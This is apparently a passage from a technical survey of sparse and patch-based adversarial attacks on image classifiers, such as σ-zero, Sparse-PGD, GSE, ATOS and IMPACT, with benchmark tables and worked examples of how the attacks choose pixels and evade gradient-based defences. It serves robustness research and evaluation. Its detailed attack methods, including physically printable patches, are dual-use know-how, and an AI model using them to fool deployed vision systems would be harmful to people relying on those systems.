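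Changing so few values per step would be slow, so ℓ1-APGD starts by changing 20% of them. After every 4% of the run, it counts the changed values in the best image so far and limits the next steps to two thirds of that number. The step size starts at ε and shrinks while the count has nearly stopped falling. Otherwise, it returns to ε and the attack restarts from its best image. These rules make the changes sparser over time, but they don't set a final count.

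### How much ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped how far any single channel value could move. They tried six caps, from 64/255 down to 2/255, and no cap. The main tests used six normally trained networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an ℓ1 budget of 4 on the CIFAR images and 20 on ImageNet.

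To use a whole ℓ1 budget of 4, an attack must change at least 64 values if each change is capped at 16/255, and at least 510 if the cap is 2/255. If ℓ1 attacks depended on a few large changes, tight caps would make them ineffective.

They ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE (an older ℓ1 version of PGD) and FMN (a minimum-norm attack) for 100 steps each. In all 18 combinations of network and attack, a cap of 32/255 or tighter kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. For ℓ1-APGD, the results included:

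| Data and network | Success without a cap | Tightest cap that kept 95% of it | Success with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 16/255 | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.9% | 8/255 | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 97.4% | 2/255 | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 4/255 | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5% | 4/255 | 67.3% |

The attack's success rate falls gradually as the cap tightens. On a subset of CIFAR-10 images, ℓ1-APGD broke 95.6% of ResNet-18's correct predictions without a cap, 91.8% with a cap of 16/255 and 86.5% with a cap of 8/255.

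Two rows have higher success with the cap than without it. A perfect attack would never do worse without the cap, since every capped change is still allowed, so the uncapped runs must have missed solutions. On the vision transformer, success was 63.5% without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. The last figure is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate, so comparing with the uncapped run understates how much the tight cap reduces success.

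The attack needs to enforce the cap while it runs. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished ℓ1-APGD attacks to 16/255, the success rate on ResNet-18 was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the projection enforced the cap at every step. For FMN, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. An attack that enforces the cap during the run can make up for the change lost to the cap by changing other values.

For each successful capped attack, they also reran the uncapped attack with the same ℓ1 norm. They measured spread as ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals the number of changed values when all changes have the same size. On ImageNet, the median was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it. Both versions usually succeeded, so attacks with the same ℓ1 norm can differ about eightfold in how widely they spread their changes.

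On an ImageNet network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, ℓ1-APGD broke 20.8% of the images without a cap, and no tested cap kept 95% of that success rate. One explanation is that ℓ∞ training protects against small changes everywhere, which leaves large changes as the attacker's best option. SLIDE lost nothing on the same network with a cap of 4/255, but it had broken only 6.0% of the images without one.

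### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

As p increases from 1 to 2, the ℓp norm, (Σ|δ_ij|^p)^(1/p), changes from the ℓ1 norm to Euclidean length. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared values of p in this range on nine networks and four image collections. For each p, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original value, so all the attacks were about equally effective.

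Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 instead of p = 1, and they recommend values from 1.3 to 1.5 for changes that are both sparse and smooth. But they scored sparsity by how unevenly the change is distributed, and tiny changes hardly affect such scores. The Hoyer measure, one of these scores, is 0.94 out of 1 when 20 of 3,072 values change by 1. Changing all the remaining values by 0.001 lowers it only to 0.92, although the number of changed values rises from 20 to 3,072.

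The results were less favourable when measured by the number of non-zero pixels. With p near 1, attacks on vision transformers changed a large share of the image, and on adversarially trained ones they changed almost all of it. The count also depended on the algorithm. For most networks, ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels than a Frank-Wolfe attack with p = 1.01, although the two norms are nearly identical. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD only at p = 1 and the Frank-Wolfe attack everywhere else, so the peak at p = 1.3 may partly result from the change of algorithm.

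### Soft and hard thresholding

Instead of setting a limit, an attack can add a penalty for the size of the change. A proximal step handles such a penalty even where it has no useful gradient. The attack first takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, which leads to v, and then picks the u that minimises

½(u − v)² + λ · penalty(u)

for each entry. With the penalty |u|, which is the ℓ1 norm, the solution is soft thresholding: move v towards zero by λ, and stop at zero. If the penalty is 1 for any non-zero u, which is the count, keeping v costs λ and dropping it costs v²/2. The solution is hard thresholding: keep v unchanged if |v| is above √(2λ), and otherwise set it to zero. With λ = 0.08, the hard threshold is 0.4:

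| v | Soft thresholding | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| −0.90 | −0.82 | −0.90 |

Soft thresholding shrinks every change, including the ones the attack depends on most. Hard thresholding leaves large changes as they are, but a tiny difference in v can determine whether an entry is kept. The projection in ℓ1-APGD is soft thresholding with clipping, while the attack by Zhu and colleagues uses hard thresholding.

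The weight λ is hard to choose in advance, so *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) adjusts it during the attack. It gives more weight to the loss while the network still classifies the image correctly, and more weight to the size of the change once the network misclassifies it. This way, a single run replaces a series of runs with different values of λ.

### σ-zero: a smooth count with a threshold

*σ-zero* replaces the count with a formula that stays much closer to it than the ℓ1 norm does:

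smooth count = Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

The index i runs over individual channel values. The constant σ sets how large a change must be to count almost fully. A change of √σ counts as one half. The attack uses σ = 0.001, so √σ is about 0.032, or 8/255.

| Change | ℓ1 norm | Smooth count, σ = 0.1 | Smooth count, σ = 0.001 | Smooth count, σ = 0.00001 | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
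| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

A smaller σ makes the formula more accurate but also flat over more of its range, so the attack has less gradient to follow. With a large σ, the formula behaves like a sum of squares, which favours spreading the change over many pixels.

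At σ = 0.001, the penalty's slope is 2.0 at a change of 0.001, 20.5 at 0.018 and 0.07 at 0.3. The penalty therefore mainly shrinks small to medium changes and has little effect on large ones. Its effect also fades as a change approaches zero, so it never removes one completely. Without a step that sets small changes to zero, the attack changed a median of more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values.

The removal step uses a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. Each iteration of the full attack works as follows:

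1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the smooth count divided by the number of values. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the network is right, and 0 once it is wrong.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, take a step against it and clip to the pixel range. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks during the run.
3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. If the network is now wrong, raise τ by 0.01 times the step size. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
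5. Save the image if the network is wrong and fewer values have changed than in the best image so far.

Suppose the changes are 0.50, 0.305 and 0.12 with τ = 0.30. The threshold removes only the third. If the network misclassifies the image, τ can rise to 0.31 and remove the second in the next iteration, unless that change has grown in the meantime. If the network classifies the image correctly again, the loss becomes nonzero and τ falls.

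The threshold strongly affects which entries change. The first step moves the entry with the largest gradient by 1 before clipping, so any entry with less than 30% of that gradient moves by less than 0.3 and drops out immediately. Later, an unused entry can join the perturbation only if a single step moves it by at least τ. Once the step size is below τ, no new entry can join, much as PGD₀ fixes its choice of pixels. Large early steps and a falling τ reduce this problem.

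The developers compared σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks, using 1,000 iterations for each attack that has an iteration setting. The results below are for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and the success rates include images that the network misclassified before any attack. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, and EAD is an ℓ1 attack.

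| Attack | Success within 24 changed values | Median changed values | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 76.5% | 11 | 0.73 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 66.0% | 16 | 4.68 |
| FMN | 48.9% | 26 | 0.59 |
| PDPGD | 26.8% | 63 | 0.64 |
| SparseFool | 18.7% | 3,072 | 11.31 |
| EAD | 16.3% | 90 | 1.92 |

The two ℓ1 attacks had the lowest success within 24 values. SparseFool's median covers the whole image, which is surprising because Modas and colleagues reported about 25 changed pixels for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The networks and possibly the settings differ, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

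On the same network with k = 24, σ-zero reached 77.1%, compared with 72.5% for Sparse-RS, 66.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 38.2% for PGD₀, all of which are fixed-budget attacks. σ-zero also had the best results on all four ImageNet networks in the main comparison. Sparse-PGD was ahead by up to 1.9 points on one CIFAR-10 network, and Sparse-RS by 0.8 points on one MNIST network at k = 24. All of these tests count channel values, whereas Sparse-PGD normally selects whole pixels, so the results don't show which attack is better with a pixel budget.

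### What the measures guarantee about the count

No channel value can change by more than 1, so the ℓ1 norm never exceeds the number of changed values. Every term of the smooth count is below 1, so the smooth count is always lower than that number. An attack can therefore change more than k values while keeping either measure at or below k.

| Method | Guarantee about the number of changed values |
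|---|---|
| Limit on the ℓ1 norm, or on an ℓp norm with p above 1 | None, since every value may change |
| Soft or hard thresholding with a fixed λ | Small changes become exactly zero, but any number may remain |
| Smooth count alone | None |
| σ-zero with its threshold | Every remaining change is at least τ, but no limit applies in advance |
| Projection in PGD₀ | At most k locations |

An attacker could keep only the k largest changes from an ℓ1 attack, but the attack never optimised the resulting image. Rounding a relaxed mask has the same weakness.

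### Comparing minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

SparseFool and σ-zero don't target a particular k, which affects their results when they are evaluated at a fixed k. SparseFool changes a median of 13 pixels on the normally trained ResNet-18, so its success rate at k = 10 would be below 50%. It stops at the first misclassification it finds, even if that takes 11 pixels and the limit is 10. A fixed-budget attack searches only within the limit and can use all k locations to raise the loss, even if fewer would be enough.

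The comparison can also be unfair in the other direction. PGD₀ usually changes all k pixels, so its median number of changes is a poor measure of how few it needs. Because PGD₀ needs a new run for each k, a comparison of running times should cover every k the tester wants to examine.

In its fixed-budget tests, *σ-zero* stops as soon as it finds a successful change within the budget k. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this reduced the average number of forward and backward passes from 2,000 to 650. Success at k = 24 changed only slightly, from 76.5% to 77.1%, because the full run already saves the sparsest successful change it finds. Early stopping makes the running times comparable, but the attack still searches for the fewest changes instead of the strongest attack with 24 changes.

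## Choosing patches instead of single pixels

The attacks described so far mostly choose individual pixels or colour channels, so the changed pixels can be anywhere in the image. Patch attacks instead treat a block of neighbouring pixels, such as a 3×3 square, as one location. The attacker can usually set the pixels in the block to any values.

Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024) point out in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* that earlier patch attacks solved only part of this problem. Some optimise the values of patches in fixed positions, some move patches with fixed values, and some allow only one patch.

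### Three problems that share the word "patch"

In some papers, the attacker picks k cells of a fixed grid, such as the 196 patches of a vision transformer. The cells never overlap, so this is the single-pixel problem with larger locations. A cell's score is the slope times the value, summed over all its pixels and channels. The masks described earlier work unchanged.

In other papers, the attacker can place k patches anywhere, and the patches may overlap. If a 4×4 patch moves by one pixel, it still covers 12 of the same 16 pixels, so neighbouring positions have similar scores. An attack that takes the k highest scores may pick almost the same patch k times.

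Some attacks use a single patch that the attacker moves around the image. The patch's position is a pair of whole numbers, so it has no gradient. If the patch keeps its values when it moves, shifting it by one pixel also puts every value on a different pixel of the image. The attacker can run the model on a few nearby positions and keep the best one, or choose the position before optimising the values. Dutta and Zhang (2025) search for the position first in *IAP*, an attack designed to make the patch hard to notice.

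The number of choices differs a lot between these problems, even for the same image and patch size:

| Problem | Choices with 4×4 patches on a 32×32 image | What the gradient provides |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells of a fixed grid | 2,016 | A separate score for each cell |
| Two patches at any position | 353,220 | A score for each position, but neighbours share pixels |
| One patch that moves | 841 | A direction for the values, but not for the position |

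Larger images allow many more patch placements. Two 10×10 patches can be placed on a 224×224 image in about 1.07 billion ways, which is still far fewer than the number of ways to choose 20 single pixels from a small photograph.

### Sparse-PGD with a mask over positions

Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to k patches at any position. The attack keeps one logit per position instead of one per pixel. For r×r patches on an h×w image, there are (h − r + 1)(w − r + 1) positions, because every patch has to fit inside the image. The k highest logits give a binary mask v over positions, and the attack expands v into a pixel mask m:

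m = min( TConv(v, K), 1 )

K is the kernel, here an r×r block of ones. TConv is a transposed convolution, which places a copy of K on the image at every selected position and adds the copies together. Where two patches overlap, the sum is 2, and the minimum clips it to 1.

On the way back, the attack first computes the mask gradient g_m for every pixel, as before. An ordinary convolution then adds up these numbers under the kernel at each position:

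g_v = Conv(g_m, K)

A position's score is its entry of g_v multiplied by σ′ of its logit. Everything else works as in single-pixel Sparse-PGD. The values p still cover the whole image, so every possible patch position has its own values before the attack selects it.

Other kernels produce patches of other shapes, such as stars, hearts or letters. A kernel with a single 1 gives the single-pixel attack, and a kernel as tall as the image selects whole columns.

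For patches, Zhong and Liu update both the values and the logits with steps one twentieth as long as those for single pixels. They draw new random logits only after the mask has stayed the same for 50 iterations, instead of 3. They probably need the shorter steps and longer wait because a patch has dozens of values that must work together and take time to settle.

### Two overlapping patches by hand

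In a grey-scale 4×4 image, a 2×2 patch can occupy 3 × 3 = 9 positions, which we label by the row and column of the patch's top-left pixel. Suppose the attack, with k = 2, has selected (1,1) and (2,2), which share one pixel.

| Image row | Sum of the stamps | Pixel mask after clipping | Mask gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.1, 1.0, 0.2, 0 |
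| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.2 |

The two patches change seven pixels instead of eight. To score position (1,1), the convolution adds up the four mask gradients under that patch: 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.6. The scores of all nine positions are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
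| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The current pair has the two highest scores, so if the logits are equal, this update tends to keep it. But both scores include the shared pixel, which the attack can change only once. Together the two patches are worth 1.6 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.1. Positions (1,1) and (3,3) don't overlap and are worth 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5, so they are the better choice.

The double counting happens because the backward pass ignores the clipping. The exact derivative isn't usable either, because the sum is exactly 1, the clipping limit, wherever a single patch covers a pixel, and the derivative doesn't exist at that point. Sparse-PGD can still move away from a poor pair of overlapping patches when the slopes change or when it draws new random logits.

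### Counting patches when they overlap

Zhong and Liu measure the size of a patch change by its group ℓ0 norm, the smallest number of patches that cover every changed pixel. This can be smaller than the number of patches the attack selected. In the 4×4 image, patches at (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3) together change the top two rows. The patches at (1,1) and (1,3) cover the same eight pixels, so the norm is two even though the attack selected three patches.

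Finding the smallest number of patches that cover the changed pixels is a set-cover problem, which is NP-hard in general, so Sparse-PGD limits the number of patches it selects instead. The smallest number is at most the number selected, so the attack can't exceed its budget. The limit also doesn't rule out any change that k patches can cover, where k is the budget, because the attack could select exactly those patches. If the selected patches overlap, a run may waste part of its budget.

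Zhong and Liu compared the smallest number of patches needed with the number selected, using 3×3 patches on CIFAR-10 images, for both random changes and Sparse-PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18. When fewer than five patches were selected, the smallest number was on average more than 95% of the selected number. One redundant patch out of four lowers this ratio to 75%, so fewer than one in five attacks with four patches can have included a redundant patch. The ratio falls as the number of patches grows.

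This measurement doesn't capture all the waste. The overlapping pair in the worked example changes seven pixels, one fewer than it could, but covering them still takes two patches, so its ratio is 100%. With two patches at different positions, the ratio can drop only if some of the covered pixels keep their original values.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

Zhong and Liu compared Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, which they extended to arbitrary patch shapes, and with LOAP, a white-box attack that Rao, Stutz and Schiele published in 2020. LOAP optimises the location of a single patch separately for each image, so the one-patch results are the fairer comparison.

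They tested ordinary networks, networks with adversarial training on single pixels, and networks with adversarial training on the same kind of patch as in the test. The ImageNet-100 results use 500 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The last column is sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which counts an image as broken if Sparse-RS or either version of Sparse-PGD breaks it. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent:

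| Patches | Network training | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 | Ordinary | 6.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| | Single pixels | 65.5 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 46.7 |
| | 3×3 patches | 77.5 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 | Ordinary | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| | Single pixels | 56.4 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 44.3 | 26.7 |
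| | 5×5 patches | 72.9 | 73.1 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 | Ordinary | 13.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| | Single pixels | 27.8 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| | 10×10 patches | 64.0 | 62.8 | 35.8 | 73.2 | 35.8 |

The projected version of Sparse-PGD was the strongest single attack in every row except one, where it tied. Its lead over LOAP was small on ordinary networks, which almost any attack can break, and large on the patch-trained ones. LOAP did better in one other test, on the ImageNet-100 network with single-pixel training, where it reduced robust accuracy to 10.2% with one 14×14 patch, compared with 14.6% for sAA.

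The unprojected version did much worse than the projected one on the adversarially trained networks. Updating the values of the whole image at every step may work badly when the values inside a patch have to fit together.

Zhong and Liu also attacked a single row of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 rows, so an attack could try them all. Sparse-RS still left the ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 22.5%, while projected Sparse-PGD left it with 1.0%. On ImageNet-100, with 224 rows, the figures were 54.8% and 5.2%. The difference probably comes from how the attacks choose pixel values, since a CIFAR-10 row has 96 of them and gradient steps find good ones far more efficiently than random search.

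Much of Sparse-PGD's lead on patches may have the same cause, so these results are weak evidence that it chooses good positions. A tester could check its choice for one 5×5 patch by running PGD at all 784 positions. At 100 steps each, this would take 78,400 gradient steps per image, about eight times as many as a full Sparse-PGD run.

### What patches reveal about single-pixel robustness

Training on patches made models much more robust to the same patches. Against one 5×5 patch, robust accuracy was 55.9% with patch training and 26.7% with single-pixel training. Patch training lowered clean accuracy by at most two points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, clean accuracy was 81.6% after training on 10×10 patches and 86.2% after training on single pixels.

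Zhong and Liu conclude that adversarially trained networks have trouble with types of change that were absent from their training. That is true, but two 3×3 patches change at most 18 pixels, so any successful attack with them also falls within the single-pixel budget of k = 20. At that budget, the single-pixel version of sAA left the CIFAR-10 network trained against single-pixel changes at 61.7% accuracy, while two 3×3 patches lowered it to 46.7%.

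The gap is much larger on ImageNet-100. Robust accuracy at k = 200 was 61.2% under the single-pixel attacks, but 10.0% under attacks with two 10×10 patches, which also change at most 200 pixels. The clean accuracies match in the two tests, so both presumably used the same networks. If so, the true robust accuracy at k = 200 is at most 10.0%, and the single-pixel attacks missed successful changes for at least half of the test images.

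This is probably because a search over single pixels rarely arrives at a solid block. A random choice of 200 pixels among 50,176 contains almost no adjacent pixels, and the gradient at one pixel doesn't show how much changing it would help as part of a block. Patch attacks search a far smaller set that contains many good solutions. Tests of robustness to changes in k single pixels should therefore also include patch attacks that change no more than k pixels.

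### What other patch attacks fix and optimise

Sparse-PGD and the attack by Nemcovsky and colleagues both require the attacker to set the number and shape of the patches in advance. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) and ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), start without preset patches and use penalties that favor clusters of changed pixels. *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches over the number, position, shape and values of the patches at the same time.

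| Attack | Number | Positions | Shape | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP | One | Optimised | Fixed | Optimised |
| Sparse-PGD | At most k | Optimised | Fixed | Optimised |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues | Fixed | Optimised | Fixed rectangle | Optimised |
| GSE | Follows from the penalty | Optimised | Follows from the penalty | Optimised |
| ATOS | Follows from the penalty | Optimised | Follows from the penalty | Optimised |
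| IMPACT | Optimised | Optimised | Optimised | Optimised |

### Trimming a dense attack down to patches

Nemcovsky and colleagues start with a dense attack and remove pixels in several steps, roughly halving the number each time. To decide which pixels to keep, they apply up to 1,000 random masks of the next smaller size to the current change and record the loss for each. A pixel's score is the average of these losses over all masks, counting zero for masks that leave the pixel out.

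This can find pixels that work only as a pair, as in the earlier example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1·x₃ with k = 2, where greedy selection failed. Of the three masks with two pixels, {1, 2} gives a loss of 1, while {1, 3} and {2, 3} give 0.1 each. Pixels 1 and 2 both score 1.1/3 = 0.37 and pixel 3 scores 0.07, so the attack keeps the right pair.

Reducing the number of pixels in small steps matters because it makes the random masks more likely to include pairs of pixels together. When the attack keeps half of the pixels, about a quarter of the masks contain any given pair. If it went from 50,176 pixels to 224 in one step, only about 1 mask in 50,000 would contain that pair, and 1,000 samples would almost never include such a mask. Nemcovsky and colleagues state that the method works best when the loss depends more on individual pixels than on groups that have to act together.

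Between trimming steps, PGD improves the remaining values. During these updates, it randomly switches off part of the change so that the attack doesn't depend on pixels that the next trimming step will remove.

For patches, the attack adds up the pixel scores inside each possible patch and picks the patch with the highest sum. It then sets the scores of that patch's pixels to zero and repeats. This avoids the double counting in the 4×4 example. If we use the mask gradients there as pixel scores, the attack first picks position (1,1), whose sum is 1.6. The sum at (2,2) then drops from 1.5 to 0.5, because its highest-scoring pixel has been set to zero, so the attack next picks (3,3), whose sum is still 0.9.

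Nemcovsky and colleagues tested several ImageNet networks with budgets of up to about 0.4% of the pixels. With 2×2 patches, their patch attack succeeded about as often as GreedyFool, the best rival single-pixel attack in their tests. With 4×4 patches, it succeeded less often. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, both patch sizes did clearly worse than the team's own single-pixel attack, which succeeded on every image at k = 224.

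This comparison somewhat favors the patch attack. GreedyFool, SparseFool and the attack by Zhu and colleagues are minimum-norm attacks, which tend to be at a disadvantage when attacks are compared at a fixed k, and all the competing attacks ran with default settings.

### GSE: making neighbours cheaper

Zhu and colleagues' attack can also work on groups of pixels, but it first divides the image into regions of similar colour, so the groups are as fixed as the cells of a grid. GSE gives every pixel its own penalty weight λ instead of dividing the image, and lowers the weight near pixels that have already changed.

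GSE runs in two phases. In the first, each iteration takes a gradient step, then a proximal step for the penalty Σ|δ|^(1/2), which sets small changes to zero. The attack then marks the changed pixels in a mask and blurs it, so that nearby pixels also get values above zero. For pixels with a blurred value above zero, it divides the penalty weight λ by 1 plus that value, which lowers the weight. For all other pixels, it divides λ by a constant q of at most 1, so the weight stays the same or rises.

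If a pixel has a blurred value of 0.25, each iteration multiplies its λ by 0.8, so λ falls to about a third of its starting value after five iterations. The smallest change that survives the proximal step is proportional to λ^(2/3), so it falls by about half over the same period. Changes therefore tend to spread outwards from the first pixels the attack picks. If those pixels were badly chosen, the clusters will probably grow in the wrong place.

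In the second phase, GSE keeps only the pixels whose λ ended below its starting value. It optimises their values with a penalty on Euclidean length, so the final changes are also fairly small.

Sadiku and colleagues compared GSE with two older group attacks on 10,000 images per data set. StrAttack uses ADMM with a sliding window, and FWnucl uses a Frank-Wolfe method with a group norm. A cluster is a connected set of changed pixels. The last two columns are averages over successful attacks.

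| Network | Attack | Success | Changed pixels | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | GSE | 100% | 42 | 1.7 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 118 | 7.5 |
| | FWnucl | 94.6% | 460 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | GSE | 100% | 941 | 5.1 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 3,589 | 10.8 |
| | FWnucl | 57.9% | 7,515 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | GSE | 98.5% | 14,246 | 9.2 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 16,163 | 13.5 |
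| | FWnucl | 35.1% | 26,542 | 8.8 |

GSE changed the fewest pixels on every network, but part of its lead may come from tuning. Sadiku and colleagues chose its settings to minimise the number of changed pixels plus the number of clusters, while StrAttack ran with its recommended settings. On the adversarially trained network, GSE's changes were barely sparse, covering more than a quarter of the image.

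### ATOS: counting the windows a change touches

ATOS extends the idea of a smooth count from single values to overlapping windows. A window slides across the image, and the penalty adds up one term for each of its positions b:

Σ_b [ 1 − exp( −(sum of δ² inside window b) / (2σ²) ) ]

As σ shrinks, the term for any window that contains a change approaches 1. With a single change of 0.1 in the window, the term is 0.39 at σ = 0.1 and 0.9997 at σ = 0.025. The penalty therefore approaches the number of windows that contain a change.

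Overlapping windows are useful here because they increase the penalty for scattered changes. On CIFAR-10, ATOS uses 4×4 windows and moves them one pixel at a time, so a pixel well inside the image lies in 16 windows. Changing two neighbouring pixels there affects 20 windows, while changing two distant ones affects 32. A corner pixel lies in only one window unless the attack pads the image, so the penalty may also favour changes near the edge.

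ATOS starts with a large σ, where the penalty is convex, and usually halves it every 200 iterations. Heshmati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method converges to a critical point, which need not be the best solution. Finally, ATOS rounds every pixel to one of the 256 ordinary brightness levels, which sets the smallest changes to exactly zero.

Heshmati and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This figure is not very informative by itself, because when ATOS fails on an image, it gives more weight to the loss and starts again, and it can change any number of pixels or windows.

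### IMPACT: searching without gradients

IMPACT uses no gradients, so it needs neither a relaxation nor an approximate derivative for the mask. It begins with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and combines them to produce new ones. Each candidate encodes the mask and the values in compressed form, which keeps the search manageable. A separate procedure merges nearby regions into connected, irregular patches so someone could produce them as physical stickers.

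IMPACT then keeps the mask fixed and refines only the values with another evolutionary method. This phase makes sense given the row experiments, where Sparse-RS probably failed because it couldn't find good values. Yang, Zuo and colleagues report that IMPACT clearly outperforms several existing patch attacks, which they credit to optimising number, position, shape and values together.

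## When the gradient picks the wrong locations

The argument for relaxed sparse attacks has three premises:

1. The best relaxed mask is about as good as the best choice of k locations.
2. Gradient steps find a relaxed mask that is close to the best one.
3. Rounding this mask to k locations loses little.

If all three hold, the attack finds a change close to the best possible k-location change. When it fails on an image, that is good evidence that no successful change exists, so the measured robust accuracy is close to the true value.

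The small networks in earlier sections break each premise, but they are contrived, so they don't show how often the premises fail on trained networks.

Sparse-PGD depends less on the first and third premises, because the model only receives images with k changed pixels. But like PGD₀ and the other relaxed attacks, it assumes that the gradient at the current image predicts the effect of changing a pixel completely. Sparse-PGD relies on this prediction whenever it updates its scores, while an attack that moves a relaxed mask in small steps relies on it at the end, when rounding turns many slight changes into a few complete ones.

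### Networks that resist only the attack they trained on

This assumption can fail badly under adversarial training, which attacks the current network on each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Training can do this by making the network resist changes that used to fool it, or by altering the gradients so that the attack no longer finds the changes that still work. The second outcome is gradient masking, which lowers the training loss just as real robustness does.

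Zhong and Liu tested four CIFAR-10 networks trained on sparse adversarial examples, two on examples from PGD₀ and two on examples from 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD. They call plain adversarial training with Sparse-PGD sAT. The variant sTRADES uses the TRADES loss, which combines the usual loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked images. In both sAT and sTRADES, the attack picks the projected or unprojected gradient at random for each batch. It can change up to 120 pixels during training, although the tests allow only 20, because training with a larger budget makes the network more robust.

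The table gives robust accuracies in per cent at k = 20. The Sparse-PGD column shows whichever of its two versions was stronger, and sAA combines both versions with Sparse-RS.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
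| sTRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The first network would seem fairly robust if tested only with PGD₀, which leaves its accuracy at 56.0%, but successful 20-pixel changes exist for almost every image. The network's gradients are still useful, since Sparse-PGD also uses them and lowers accuracy to 9.9%. Training seems to have made the network resistant to the particular changes that PGD₀ finds.

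By contrast, no gradient attack lowers the sAT network's accuracy below 75%. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, lowers it to 36.2%, so the better version of Sparse-PGD missed successful changes for at least 39% of the test images. The sAT network is still far more robust than the PGD₀-trained one, but its accuracy under the attack used in training greatly overstates its robustness.

Zhong and Liu found a similar gap on ImageNet-100 at k = 200, where the sAT network kept 77.8% accuracy against Sparse-PGD and 61.4% against Sparse-RS. On traffic signs at k = 600, accuracy was nearly the same under the two attacks, at 88.6% and 88.4%.

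They attribute gradient masking to the projection onto the non-convex sparse budget. This can't be the whole explanation, because the budget is the same for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which Sparse-PGD fools on every image. Something about the trained network must matter as well.

### Training with a one-step attack

Running 20 attack iterations on every batch makes training slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu tried a single iteration of Sparse-PGD instead in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). Robust accuracy under sAA fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

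One of the collapsed sAT networks classified 90.4% of the images correctly after a one-step attack, but only 77.5% of the unaltered images. Since the attack depends on the correct class, the network may have learned to infer the class from the changed pixels. This kind of collapse, in which a network becomes accurate against a weak attack but remains inaccurate against stronger ones, is called catastrophic overfitting.

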